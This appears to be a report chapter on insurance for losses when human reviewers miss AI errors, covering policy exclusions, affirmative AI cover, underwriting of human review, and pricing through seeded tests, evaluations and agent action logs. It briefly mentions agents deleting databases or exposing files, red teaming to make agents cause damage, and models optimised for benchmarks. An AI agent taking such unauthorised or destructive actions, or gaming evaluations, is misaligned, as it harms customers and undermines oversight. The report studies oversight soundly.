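Suppose a reviewer at the invented company approves a wrongful refusal, and the customer claims $8,000 for her financial loss. The company holds six policies, none of which mentions AI.

| Policy | What it ordinarily covers | Would it pay the $8,000? | A missed error it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional indemnity | Mistakes in professional services | Probably, if deciding on customers' applications counts as a professional service | A surveyor approves an AI valuation that is far too high |
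| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Mistakes in technology that the company supplies to others | Only if the company supplies its decisions as a technology service | A software firm approves faulty AI code, and a client's system fails |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation | No, because her loss is purely financial | An inspector approves an unsafe part that an AI system passed |
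| Cyber | Security incidents and data breaches | Usually not | An engineer approves an agent's action that exposes customers' files |
| Employment practices | Claims by staff and job applicants | No, because she is a customer | A recruiter approves a biased tool's rejections |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against managers over how they run the company | No, unless she sues a manager personally | Shareholders sue directors who knew that reviewers approved cases unread |

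The boundaries of coverage are less clear in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* explains that a chatbot's invented answer will not usually trigger a cyber policy, because no one broke into a computer system. But Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when an AI failure stops a logistics platform.

Professional indemnity matters most for the invented company. It would pay about $105,000 of the expected $120,000 in annual losses if the deductible were $1,000 per claim, but nothing on a typical claim if the deductible were $10,000.

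Liability insurance exists largely to pay for negligence, so a careless review does not by itself exclude a claim. A motor insurer pays when its customer hits another car because she was not looking. Under California's Insurance Code, an insurer need not pay for a loss the policyholder caused wilfully, but the policyholder's negligence does not release the insurer. Claims that fall between negligence and wilful harm are more difficult. If managers knew that reviewers approved cases without reading them and did nothing, an insurer might argue that the company expected the errors.

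Having a reviewer can make a claim easier to insure. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan cite a Lloyd's Market Association report that says an underwriter may be willing to cover a person's failure to catch a language model's error, but not a fault in the policyholder's own software. In *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, Crawford (2026) warns that insurers may argue that a professional who relied on AI output without any supervision never provided a "professional service". He gives no example of a court accepting this argument. If a court did, silent cover would protect a company whose reviewer read the file and missed the error, but not one whose reviewer never opened it.

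Older clauses that do not mention AI can also remove cover. Professional indemnity policies commonly exclude losses where the policyholder has signed away some of its right to recover money from someone else, according to Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage*. The invented company accepted a $60,000 cap on what it can recover from its AI provider, so its insurer might refuse a claim on that ground even if the insurer never meant to exclude AI.

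A company can also lose cover between making an error and receiving the claim. Many professional indemnity policies are "claims-made", which means a claim falls under the policy in force when the customer makes it, possibly years after the error. *Mind the Gap* (McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mistake in a will drafted in 2026 that is discovered only after insurers have excluded AI. If a third of the invented company's 15 claims arrive in the year of the decision, the other ten fall under later policies. If the next renewal excluded AI, the company would have to pay about $80,000 for decisions it made while it still had silent cover.

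The Geneva Association (2025), a think tank whose members are insurance companies, surveyed 600 business customers in six countries. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms believed that their policies already covered generative AI risks. The survey did not check the policies, so it does not show how many of these firms were right.

### The wording of the exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers build their policies. In January 2026 it introduced three exclusions, which insurers can choose to add:

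| Form | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products sold and work completed |

The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, has one sentence removing cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI. It then defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The Insurance Services Office uses the same definition in CG 35 08.

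None of the three forms would affect the invented company's $8,000 claim, because general liability insurance already didn't cover it. The forms matter more to a manufacturer. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices. Even in that case, the manufacturer and its insurer could dispute whether the definition applies. A system that only sorts parts into good and bad creates no content in the ordinary sense, but an insurer could call each verdict a "response".

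The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion, form PC 51380, for its D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies (fiduciary insurance covers people who manage employee benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text. Like the ISO forms, the exclusion uses the phrase "arising out of", but it applies to any "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, whether proven or only alleged. Its definition of AI includes systems that produce recommendations or decisions, so the exclusion would apply to the invented company's system whether or not it is generative.

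Several examples in the Berkley form describe failures of oversight, including "inadequate or deficient policies, practices, procedures, or training relating to Artificial Intelligence". If shareholders sued directors for giving reviewers too many cases, the exclusion would apply to that suit as well as to the customers' claims. Another example is a chatbot's promise, as in the Air Canada case. Hopkins (2026), in *AI and Policy Wordings*, presented almost the same text to a Lloyd's forum in April as an example of an absolute exclusion.

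How broadly all these forms apply depends on how courts interpret the link between the AI and the loss. According to Crawford, American courts usually read "arising out of" to require only some causal connection. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Other insurers use wording that is harder to dispute, such as an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI, quoted in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026).

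A broad reading of an AI exclusion would exclude every oversight failure, since each one starts with an AI error. Crawford gives the example of an email program that suggests a reply containing a costly typo. People would normally blame the sender for not proofreading, but an overbroad exclusion could remove cover. The policyholder could argue that the cause was ordinary human negligence, which it bought insurance for, and that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. That argument seems reasonable if the exclusion says "arising out of" but weak if it says "in any way involving".

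### The market in late 2026

American insurers generally need a state regulator's approval before they can use a new exclusion. According to CSIS, the news site The Information reported on April 23, 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS also reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Neither figure measures the share of policies that contain an exclusion. Ropes & Gray note that insurers often file broader wording than they plan to use, and that several have said they don't currently plan to apply theirs. Even so, an insurer with an approved exclusion can withdraw cover at a later renewal with little warning.

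The trend, though, is fairly clearly towards exclusion. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, as saying that insurers "are moving very quickly to limit this exposure". In December, Lyons wrote that the period of silent cover was ending. Exclusions have spread unevenly between types of policy. *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, by Big I, an association of American insurance agents, reports sweeping exclusions in D&O, E&O, employment practices, fiduciary and crime policies, while cyber policies remain largely unaffected. This is bad for a company worried about missed errors, because E&O and employment practices policies are more likely than cyber policies to cover them. McNerlin and colleagues report that AI exclusions were not yet standard in the UK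 in July 2026.

### Cover that names AI

The affirmative products differ mainly in what triggers payment. The details below come from Leung and colleagues, CSIS and the Geneva Association. Leung and colleagues worked from insurers' public descriptions, and a signed contract may cover less.

| Product | What triggers payment | Launch and reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | An AI system performs worse than promised | Since 2018 |
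| Armilla | A claim over an AI model's errors, hallucinations or other underperformance | April 2025; up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| AIUC | A claim over a failure of an AI agent | July 2025; up to $50 million |
| Testudo | A claim over harm from generative AI | January 2026 |
| CFC | Depends on the policy, since CFC added AI cover to seven existing product lines | June 2026 |

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are managing general agents, which design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Munich Re carries the risk itself and offers two versions of its aiSure insurance. One covers a performance guarantee that an AI provider gives its customers. The other covers the financial losses of a company that uses AI, even if no one sues. Munich Re's experts first examine the AI system, then base the price on its error rate.

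Insuring an AI system's performance does little to cover losses from failed oversight. Suppose the invented company bought a policy that paid if its system's error rate rose above 1%. If the error rate stayed at 1% while the reviewers' catch rate fell from 70% to 40%, expected claims would double to $240,000, but the policy would pay nothing because the error rate had not risen. A liability policy such as Armilla's or AIUC's suits this risk better, since it pays when somebody brings a claim over the AI's mistake.

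Some policies that explicitly cover AI have gaps that a deployer could easily overlook. The insurer AXA XL sells a generative AI add-on to its cyber policies, but the Geneva Association says it applies mainly to companies that develop and deploy their own models and may not cover those using a service such as ChatGPT. The add-on covers negligent use of data without permission, but excludes intentional or grossly negligent acts. If an insurer applied the same limit to missed errors, it could dispute any claim in which a reviewer had approved hundreds of cases without reading them.

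Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 products, older types of policy and exclusions. Among the combinations where an insurer's position was public, 53% were explicitly covered, 27% were neither explicitly covered nor excluded, and 20% were excluded. The researchers treat the 53% as an upper bound because they counted a threat as covered if marketing material named it. They also gave a small specialist product the same weight as an exclusion that might appear in thousands of companies' policies.

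Insurers also have little claims history for these products, according to an Insurance Times article on affirmative cover, including the AI cover in Hiscox's professional indemnity insurance for technology companies. CSIS calls the specialist products "boutique" and puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million. Either limit would be ample for the invented company, whose expected claims are $120,000 a year, but not for a company facing a large class action.

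### What underwriters ask about human review

Insurers have begun to ask applicants who checks the AI. According to Francis-Pike and colleagues, underwriters are starting to request evidence about staff training and "human-in-the-loop" procedures. CSIS reports that the insurer Beazley makes answering structured questions about AI governance a condition of cover. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Hopkins suggests that application forms ask "Who would be checking the output and what are their qualifications?" Browne Jacobson would ask whether a person always reviews important decisions, and whether a law firm checks all AI-generated work before it reaches a court or client.

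These questions are a sensible start, but most establish only that a review process exists. McNerlin and colleagues observe that human review ranges from a rigorous, documented process to "a cursory sign-off" by someone without the necessary expertise or time. A company at either end of that range could truthfully answer that a person reviews every decision. None of the published questions covers how many errors reviewers catch, although a company that had run a seeded test could answer that in one line.

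### When cover depends on human review

An insurer that relies on an applicant's answer has to decide what happens if it proves untrue. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, advise insurers to require human oversight. That is good advice for preventing losses, but the requirement could remove cover just when oversight fails. The consequences depend on the legal form that the insurer gives it. The examples in this table are invented:

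| Form | Example | What usually follows if it proves untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of cover | "We pay only if a person reviewed the decision" | The insurer refuses the claims that do not meet the condition |
| Warranty | "The company promises that a person reviews every decision" | Traditionally, all cover ends from the moment of the breach; modern laws are often milder |
| Statement in the application | "Does a person review every decision?" "Yes" | The insurer may cancel the policy from the start, or pay less |
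| Rating factor | A lower premium for a catch rate above 70% | The insurer corrects the premium and still pays claims |

The effect of a condition depends on what counts as review. If the insurer required only that somebody open the file, the invented company would lose cover for decisions that its staff approved without opening it. If four of its 15 claims came from such decisions, the company would have to pay $32,000 itself. If the insurer required competent review, it could refuse ten of the 15 claims, because competent reviewers would have caught the errors behind them, and pay only $40,000 of the $120,000. The policy would then cover no oversight failures, only AI errors that nobody could have been expected to catch.

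In *Fraser v. Furman* (1967), England's Court of Appeal considered an insurance policy that required an employer to take reasonable precautions against accidents. It held that only recklessness would breach this condition, because a stricter reading would defeat the purpose of insuring against negligence. A court might read a vague requirement of "adequate human oversight" in the same way, but it would have less freedom to do so with a precise requirement, such as a minimum of two minutes of review per case.

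Warranties can be even harsher, because one lapse can affect unrelated claims. Under the traditional English rule, one unreviewed decision in March could have ended the invented company's cover for the rest of the year. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, a breach generally suspends cover only until the company puts it right. The insurer must also pay if the company shows that the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely, so a customer whose file a reviewer had read carefully could still be paid. American rules vary by state.

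In many American states, an insurer can cancel a policy from the start if the application contained a false statement that was material, meaning that the truth would have changed the insurer's decision to offer cover or the price. The 2015 Act is less severe unless the company made the statement deliberately or recklessly. An insurer that would have charged more can reduce each payment in proportion. Suppose the insurer charged $150,000 because the invented company said that a person reviewed every decision, and would have charged $200,000 had it known the truth. It would pay 75% of each claim, or $6,000 of the $8,000.

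The National Law Review article warns that even a diligent answer about AI use may be out of date before the next renewal. If the invented company truthfully said in its application that a person reviewed every decision, but later let 40% take effect automatically, it could still breach a warranty or a term requiring it to report changes.

No insurer appears to have published wording that makes payment depend on a person having reviewed an AI output, and no reported court case appears to have been decided on such a term. The closest wording is in policy additions that Ropes & Gray describes, which require companies to disclose how they use and govern AI. The firm says the quality of that governance can then affect both the price of the policy and whether the insurer pays at all.

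Two lawsuits over cyber insurance involved similar promises. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, a second login check, but Travelers found after a ransomware attack that this protected only the manufacturer's firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. In 2015, Columbia Casualty sued the hospital operator Cottage Health to recover a $4.1 million settlement over a data breach. The insurer relied on an exclusion for failing to maintain the security measures described in the application. The court dismissed the suit without deciding whether the exclusion applied, because the policy required the parties to try to resolve the dispute out of court first.

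Human review would be harder to verify than multi-factor authentication. A login check is on or off, but a reviewer can open a file, wait two minutes and approve it without thinking. The quality of review therefore works better as a factor in setting the premium than as a condition of coverage. The insurer can charge more when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, and still pay the claim when they miss one. A condition makes more sense for steps that a company fully controls and can prove, such as keeping its logs.

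### Berliner's nine criteria

Whether insurers should offer this cover at all depends on whether the risk is insurable. The usual checklist comes from Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). The Geneva Association applied its nine criteria to generative AI as a whole. The last column applies them to oversight failures at the invented company:

| Criterion | The Geneva Association's concern | The invented company |
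|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | It is hard to tell whether failures are random | Single misses look random, but one update can cause many |
| Maximum possible loss | Large disruption, or errors that go on for a long time | About $40 million if every decision in a year were wrong and nobody noticed |
| Average loss | Misinformation and fines can be expensive | $8,000 |
| Loss frequency | There are few data now, but enough claims are likely in the medium term | 15 claims a year |
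| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to verify how companies manage AI | The insurer cannot see the miss rate |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small firms | The price depends on how well the company can prove its catch rate |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers may offer too little cover | A modest limit is enough in a normal year |
| Public policy | Harmful or biased content may make cover unacceptable | Cover for negligence is normal, but cover for deliberate discrimination is not |
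| Legal permissibility | The law on AI is still changing | Insurers can usually cover compensation, but not always fines |

In their summary of the Geneva Association's assessment, Jia and colleagues list maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the criteria that pose the most serious problems. CSIS also counts three outright failures but lists loss frequency instead of average loss. It gives the number of other criteria under strain as five in one place and six in another. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion.

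Leung and colleagues are more optimistic about one common kind of error, hallucinations. They condense the criteria to six and judge that hallucinations meet all of them, partly because several insurers already quote a price for the risk. Their finding is compatible with the Geneva Association's, which rated all uses of generative AI together, including deepfakes and disruption across whole industries. The size of the average loss is a serious problem for a hospital, or for a company whose agent can delete its databases, but hardly one for the invented company, which has a steady flow of small claims.

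Information asymmetry is a problem for all of them. If an insurer cannot tell good reviewers from bad ones, it has to charge both the same, and the companies with the worst reviewers have the most reason to buy, which economists call adverse selection. The Geneva Association's survey found that firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance than others, which may be a sign of this. Some of these firms may simply have learned to take the risk seriously, but an insurer could not tell from their applications which ones had also improved their reviewing.

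## Setting a price for the cover

The invented company can expect to pay $120,000 a year in claims. An insurer would charge more than that to cover them, and how much more depends on its expenses, its profit and how sure it is of the estimate.

### From expected loss to premium

Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, call the expected cost of claims the pure premium. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations* gives a simple formula for turning it into a price:

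Premium = (pure premium + fixed expenses) ÷ (1 − variable expense rate − profit rate)

Fixed expenses, such as office costs and salaries, do not depend on the premium. Variable expenses, such as a broker's commission and premium taxes, are a percentage of the premium, as is profit.

The profit rate depends on how much capital the insurer holds to pay claims when premiums fall short. In the textbook's example, the insurer holds $1 of capital for every $2 of premium, and its investors want 12% a year on that capital after tax. With tax at 30%, the insurer needs a profit before tax of 8.6% of the premium. Investing the capital earns it 2.5% of the premium, so the other 6.1% must come from the premium itself.

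Suppose the invented company's insurer also needs 6.1%, has variable expenses of 25% and spends $12,500 on fixed expenses. A policy with no deductible would then cost $132,500 ÷ 0.689, or about $192,300. The company would pay $1.60 for each dollar of expected claims. Many claims arrive long after the premium, so the insurer could earn interest in the meantime and charge a little less. If it paid claims two years later on average and earned 5% a year, the premium would fall by about $16,000.

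The $192,300 includes no separate charge for uncertainty. Even if 15 claims a year is the right average, the actual number will have a standard deviation of about four claims, or $31,000. One common pricing rule adds a multiple of this standard deviation to the expected loss. The insurer could instead hold more capital and charge for that. If it held $1 for every $1 of premium, it would need a profit rate of 12.1%, and the premium would be about $210,700. An insurer that did both for the same uncertainty would be charging for it twice.

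### What a seeded test is worth

The insurer may know much less about the reviewers than this. If it knows only that they catch between 40% and 85% of errors, the expected loss could be anywhere from $60,000 to $240,000. Treating every catch rate in that range as equally likely gives an average of $150,000. The standard deviation of a year's losses doubles to about $62,000, because it now includes uncertainty about the catch rate as well as chance variation in losses.

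Now suppose the company runs a seeded test and its reviewers catch 210 of 300 planted errors. If the insurer knows the other parts of the loss equation, the likely range for the expected loss narrows to $100,000–$140,000. The table compares the two premiums, using an invented charge for uncertainty of a quarter of the standard deviation.

| | Catch rate between 40% and 85% | 210 of 300 planted errors caught |
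|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $150,000 | $120,000 |
| Charge for uncertainty | $15,600 | $8,200 |
| Fixed expenses | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Variable expenses (25%) | $64,600 | $51,000 |
| Profit (6.1%) | $15,800 | $12,500 |
| Premium | $258,500 | $204,200 |

The test saves the company about $54,300 a year. Roughly $43,500 of that comes from showing that its reviewers are better than the insurer had assumed, and $10,800 from the smaller charge for uncertainty. A company with worse reviewers could therefore lose money by testing. If its reviewers caught half of the planted errors, its premium would rise to about $323,500. A company would break even at a catch rate of about 61%.

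A test reduces the premium by about $9,700 on average across catch rates from 40% to 85%. If an expert earning $90 an hour needs 20 minutes to prepare and confirm each planted error, the test costs about $9,000. The average company therefore barely recovers its money through the lower premium, while the invented company gets back six times what it spent. Planting 1,000 errors instead of 300 would reduce the premium by only about another $400.

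Companies often have some idea of how good their reviewers are, and those that expect a poor result can decline the test. An insurer should therefore charge untested companies more than $258,500. If every company with a catch rate above 61% took the test, the rest would catch about 50% on average and have an expected loss of nearly $200,000 each. The higher price would then persuade some of them to take the test too.

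### How much weight a claims record deserves

Insurers usually rely on a policyholder's past claims when they have enough of them. They use credibility theory to decide how much weight to give that record. In their standard actuarial textbook, Werner and Modlin first consider how many claims an insurer needs to rely on the record alone. A common requirement is enough claims that the observed number has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its true average.

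If claims arrive independently, the standard deviation of their number is the square root of the average. About 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations, so the average number has to be at least:

(1.645 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,082 claims

The invented company would take 72 years to produce them at 15 claims a year. A looser standard, within 10% instead of 5%, requires 271 claims, which would take 18 years.

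Even 1,082 claims are too few to estimate total losses if claims differ in size. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows how to adjust the standard. If the standard deviation of claim sizes equals the average claim, the company needs twice as many claims, which would take 144 years to collect. It needs even more if claims come in clusters, as they might after a faulty update.

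A company with fewer claims gets a price that blends its own record with a wider rate, such as the average for similar companies:

Estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × wider rate

Z is the weight given to the company's own record. Under the usual rule, it is the square root of the number of claims divided by the number needed for full weight. One year's 15 claims give the invented company a Z of 12%. If its own losses are $1.20 per decision and the wider rate is $2.00, the blended estimate is $1.91. After five years with the same results, the estimate would still be $1.79, so a careful company would spend years paying for other companies' mistakes.

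The square-root rule can give a company's record too little weight, because it ignores how much companies differ from one another. If they differ a lot, the wider rate is a poor guide to any one of them. A formula named after the actuary Hans Bühlmann takes this into account:

Z = N ÷ (N + K)

N is the number of years of data, and K is the average year-to-year variance within a company divided by the variance between companies. Suppose that similar companies have catch rates spread evenly from 40% to 85%, and so expect between 7.5 and 30 claims a year. K is then about 0.44, and one full year of claims gets a weight of 69% instead of 12%. On these assumptions, 72 years is far too pessimistic. But K is hard to estimate without data from many companies, and a full year's claims would take some time to arrive. If only a third arrive in the year of the decision, the company would have five claims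 by the end of that year.

Choosing the wider rate also takes judgement. Werner and Modlin say it should be accurate, unbiased and independent of the company's own record, among other things. A rate that included companies with no human review would be too high for the invented company. A rate drawn from companies that use the same AI model might not be independent, since one fault could distort every record in the group.

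Both records also become less useful when the AI system changes, and Bühlmann's formula does not account for this because it assumes that the risk stays constant. If the company replaces its system every year, five years of claims describe five different systems. Using only the latest year would avoid this but leave very few claims. To collect 1,082 claims within a version's first year, an insurer would need about 217 similar companies with comparable systems. By the time most of the remaining claims arrived, many of those companies would have switched to another version.

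One partial solution is to take only the percentage change from the wider group and apply it to the invented company's own estimate. If a new model reduced losses per decision by 10% across the group, the insurer could lower the company's estimate from $1.20 to $1.08. This works well if the new model affects every company similarly, but the estimate would be too low if the invented company's reviewers were unusually bad at catching the errors that remained.

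Tests provide information sooner than claims do. A year with 15 claims is compatible with a true average loss of about $67,000 to $198,000. The test with 300 planted errors narrows the range as much as about eight and a half years of claims would, and the company can repeat it after an update. However, the test measures only the catch rate, so the price will still be wrong if the insurer is wrong about the AI system's error rate or about how many missed errors lead to claims.

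### Evaluations in place of claims

Insurers could extend the same idea to the AI system by testing how often it fails instead of waiting for claims. Trout and colleagues build their pricing formula around such tests in their report of July 2026:

Premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The system factor adjusts it for the AI system's design and safeguards. The sector factor adjusts it for the industry, since a mistake usually costs more in financial services than in stock control. The accumulation factor is a charge for faults that could hit many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic, and it has no separate term for expenses.

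Insurers would estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations, which run the system on tasks resembling its real work and count its mistakes. They would estimate severity from the cost of past incidents and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible. If testers cannot get an agent to make an unauthorised payment, the insurer has less reason to fear a very large claim. Some certification standards already require new technical tests every quarter.

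These tests improve on a claims table because they measure the current version of the particular system that the insurer is covering. Two companies that build on the same foundation model can have very different failure rates because they add different instructions and safeguards.

Trout and colleagues propose measuring exposure from usage data, much as some car insurers record how far and how well their customers drive. The AI provider could supply the number of requests directly. Trout and colleagues also suggest asking applicants about their override rate, which is a poor guide to the catch rate.

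Human review fits awkwardly into the formula. A performance evaluation of the invented company's AI system alone would find that it gets 1% of decisions wrong, which means an expected loss of $400,000 a year without review. The insurer would then have to account for the reviewers through the system factor. Trout and colleagues cite as precedents discounts of up to about 40% for safety in nuclear insurance and up to 25% in cyber insurance. The invented company's reviewers prevent 70% of the loss, which reduces it to $120,000 a year, but with a 40% discount the company would pay as if it expected to lose $240,000. It would be better to include the measured catch rate in the probability and not give a second discount for the same reviewers.

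Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as evidence that careful underwriting pays. They compare the share of premiums that the 20 largest American insurance groups spent on claims. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. Better selection of customers and better security advice probably explain some of the difference. But the comparison defines the best insurers as those that spent the smallest share on claims, so some of them may have been lucky.

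The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re doubts that current evaluations can support a price. Its June 2026 report said that they "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose" (quoted in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*). Gallagher Re mainly criticises benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. It accepts that benchmarks help in controlled settings but says they do not fully represent how a system handles unclear or unpredictable requests (Mixides 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Developers also increasingly optimise their models for the tests, which raises scores more than it improves reliability in use.

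Two of Gallagher Re's other objections apply to more than benchmarks. An insurer needs to know whether many customers' systems would fail together, which testing one system cannot show. Independent testers also need access to the model. Anthropic had released its Mythos model only to a vetted group of partners. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested it, but Gallagher Re wanted wider access for evaluators. Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, told Global Reinsurance that without wider access insurers "could end up loading for uncertainty rather than reflecting actual risk." For the invented company, that loading raises the price from $204,200 to $258,500.

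The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Trout and colleagues also call benchmarks blunt instruments and recommend them mainly for initially sorting applicants. Pocock, in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, calls robust evaluation a critical foundation for the market. Like Gallagher Re, Trout and colleagues recommend testing models with realistic requests and deliberate attacks, and continuing to test as developers update them.

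Neither side has shown that test results predict claims. Joerg Proeve, the insurance adviser who wrote the Insurance Thought Leadership article, says he has seen no public demonstration that links an AI test score all the way to the frequency and cost of losses. Until someone publishes one, an insurer can use tests to rank companies with some confidence, but has to rely on judgement to convert the ranking into dollar amounts.

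Proeve also objects that Armilla and AIUC evaluate the AI systems they insure. An insurer normally has a reason to test honestly, because it pays the claims if the result is too generous. That reason is weaker for these two companies, since other insurers carry the risk. An independent tester would help, as long as the company seeking cover could not choose the easiest test.

Most of the market does not yet base prices on the quality of human oversight. Proeve reports that a technology company can buy an ordinary errors and omissions policy with AI cover added, at a price based on its revenue, number of employees, line of business and past claims. Two companies alike in these respects would pay the same even if one had reviewers who caught 90% of errors and the other had no reviewers.

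### Pricing from the agent's action log

An insurer could also price each task separately, using the record of what the AI agent did. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose this because the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another. They calculate the expected claim from a single task as:

Expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

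Here p is the chance of a loss, and v is a discount for cases where it would be unclear from the log that the agent caused the loss. ρ is the share of each loss that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the limit. The last part of the formula subtracts D from S and caps the result at C.

For the invented company, p is 0.015% per decision. With a $1,000 deductible, a clear log, no shared losses and a limit well above $8,000, the expected claim is $1.05 per decision, or $105,000 a year. The premium then adds a charge for very bad outcomes:

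Premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR95

CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses θ, a percentage added to the expected claim, and λ, the weight on the worst cases.

To estimate p, Xu and colleagues score every action in the log. The most important part of the score is a rating of how hard the action is to reverse, which is 0 for reading a file, 0.9 for a completed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion. They multiply this rating by a weighted sum of four others: how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when the action came in the task, and how clearly a loss could be traced to the action. An action that changes nothing therefore adds no risk, whatever its other ratings. The score for the whole task gives extra weight to the riskiest actions, so that a dangerous step is not obscured by many harmless ones.

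In the paper's worked example, an agent takes ten actions, which include fixing a date error and then changing a live database. Nearly all the risk comes from the database change. The formula gives a 22% chance of loss with $29,200 at stake, an expected loss of $6,453 and a CVaR95 of about $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administration fee, the premium is $12,324. Few customers would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one task. The same score is more useful for alerts, because it would trigger one just before the database change, when a person could still stop it.

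#### What the simulated losses can show

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for every customer was wrong by an average of $17,700 per task, while the price based on the customer, the task and the log was wrong by $569. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

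The 97% improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the log nearly contained the answer. The simulation gave each task a true chance of failure, then produced the log's ratings by adding small random errors to that chance. The "correct" price was also an expected loss from the simulation, since no insurer had settled claims to compare it with.

The signal is much weaker in real logs. On 5,000 records of AI agents doing coding tasks, the score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions reached 68%, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer disputing a price. Many failed coding tasks also cause no loss, so predicting failure is different from predicting loss.

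A simulation can still test the pricing formula. With λ at 0.3, as in the database example, premiums covered claims and administration costs in only 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but made cover too expensive for many customers. An insurer using the formula would need a higher charge for bad outcomes, substantial capital or insurance of its own. This warning is useful even if the dollar amounts are wrong, but the simulation cannot show how often real agents cause losses or what those losses cost.

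Xu and colleagues also asked an expert to check the labels for 300 real logs, and the expert accepted 295 unchanged. This supports the labelling rules, but the expert saw the suggested labels first, so automation bias may have raised the figure. Including a few deliberately wrong labels would have shown how carefully the expert checked. In the reviewed audit, the reasoning behind the loss was rated fully sound in only 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. Xu and colleagues say the audit does not confirm the size of the losses.

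#### Where the reviewer comes in

When Xu and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 real coding logs, adding controls, such as sending a task for human review, reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, but accurate pricing alone did not. A rule that intervened whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost cut this tail loss by 72%, to $3,069, while intervening in 18.8% of tasks. A simpler rule that stopped every deletion, database change and financial action intervened in 25.7% of tasks and left a tail loss of $5,018.

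The logs were real, but both the losses and the benefit of review came from the labelling rules. In the model, an intervention prevents a fixed share of the expected loss for each type of customer. The 72% reduction therefore depends on how good the reviewers are assumed to be, and the study did not measure the performance of real reviewers. If real reviewers approved most of what the system sent them, the reduction would be much smaller.

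An insurer can't tell from the agent's log how well a company's reviewers catch errors. Suppose two companies have identical AI systems and customers, but one has reviewers who catch 40% of errors and the other has reviewers who catch 90%. Their agents could propose the same actions and get the same risk scores, even though the first company's expected loss is $240,000 a year and the second's is $40,000. The insurer would need to replace the assumed benefit of review with each company's own results from seeded tests, in which known errors are planted for reviewers to find.

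Action-log pricing also works only for agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because the insurer needs comparable past tasks. Xu and colleagues exclude agents that set their own goals, and they want a new assessment or price after a major model update. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, goes further and prices each action before the agent takes it. If the price exceeds what remains of a fixed risk budget, the agent must take a safer action, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve. When a person must approve the action, the final safeguard is again a reviewer whose catch rate nobody has measured.

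### Choosing between review and cover

Review prevents losses, while insurance transfers them to someone else for a price. The invented company's reviewers save $280,000 in claims over 100,000 decisions, or $2.80 per check, so reviewing every decision pays only if a check costs less than that. At one minute per decision and $30 an hour, a check costs $0.50, well below the break-even price. If each of the 1,980 correct decisions that reviewers wrongly stop costs $20 to put right, the break-even price falls to $2.40.

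A thorough ten-minute check would cost $5. Even if it caught every error, it would save only $4 per decision, so the company could not justify it for all of them. It might be worthwhile for the riskiest. In general, a check pays if:

Chance that the decision is wrong × catch rate × expected claims cost of a missed error > cost of the check

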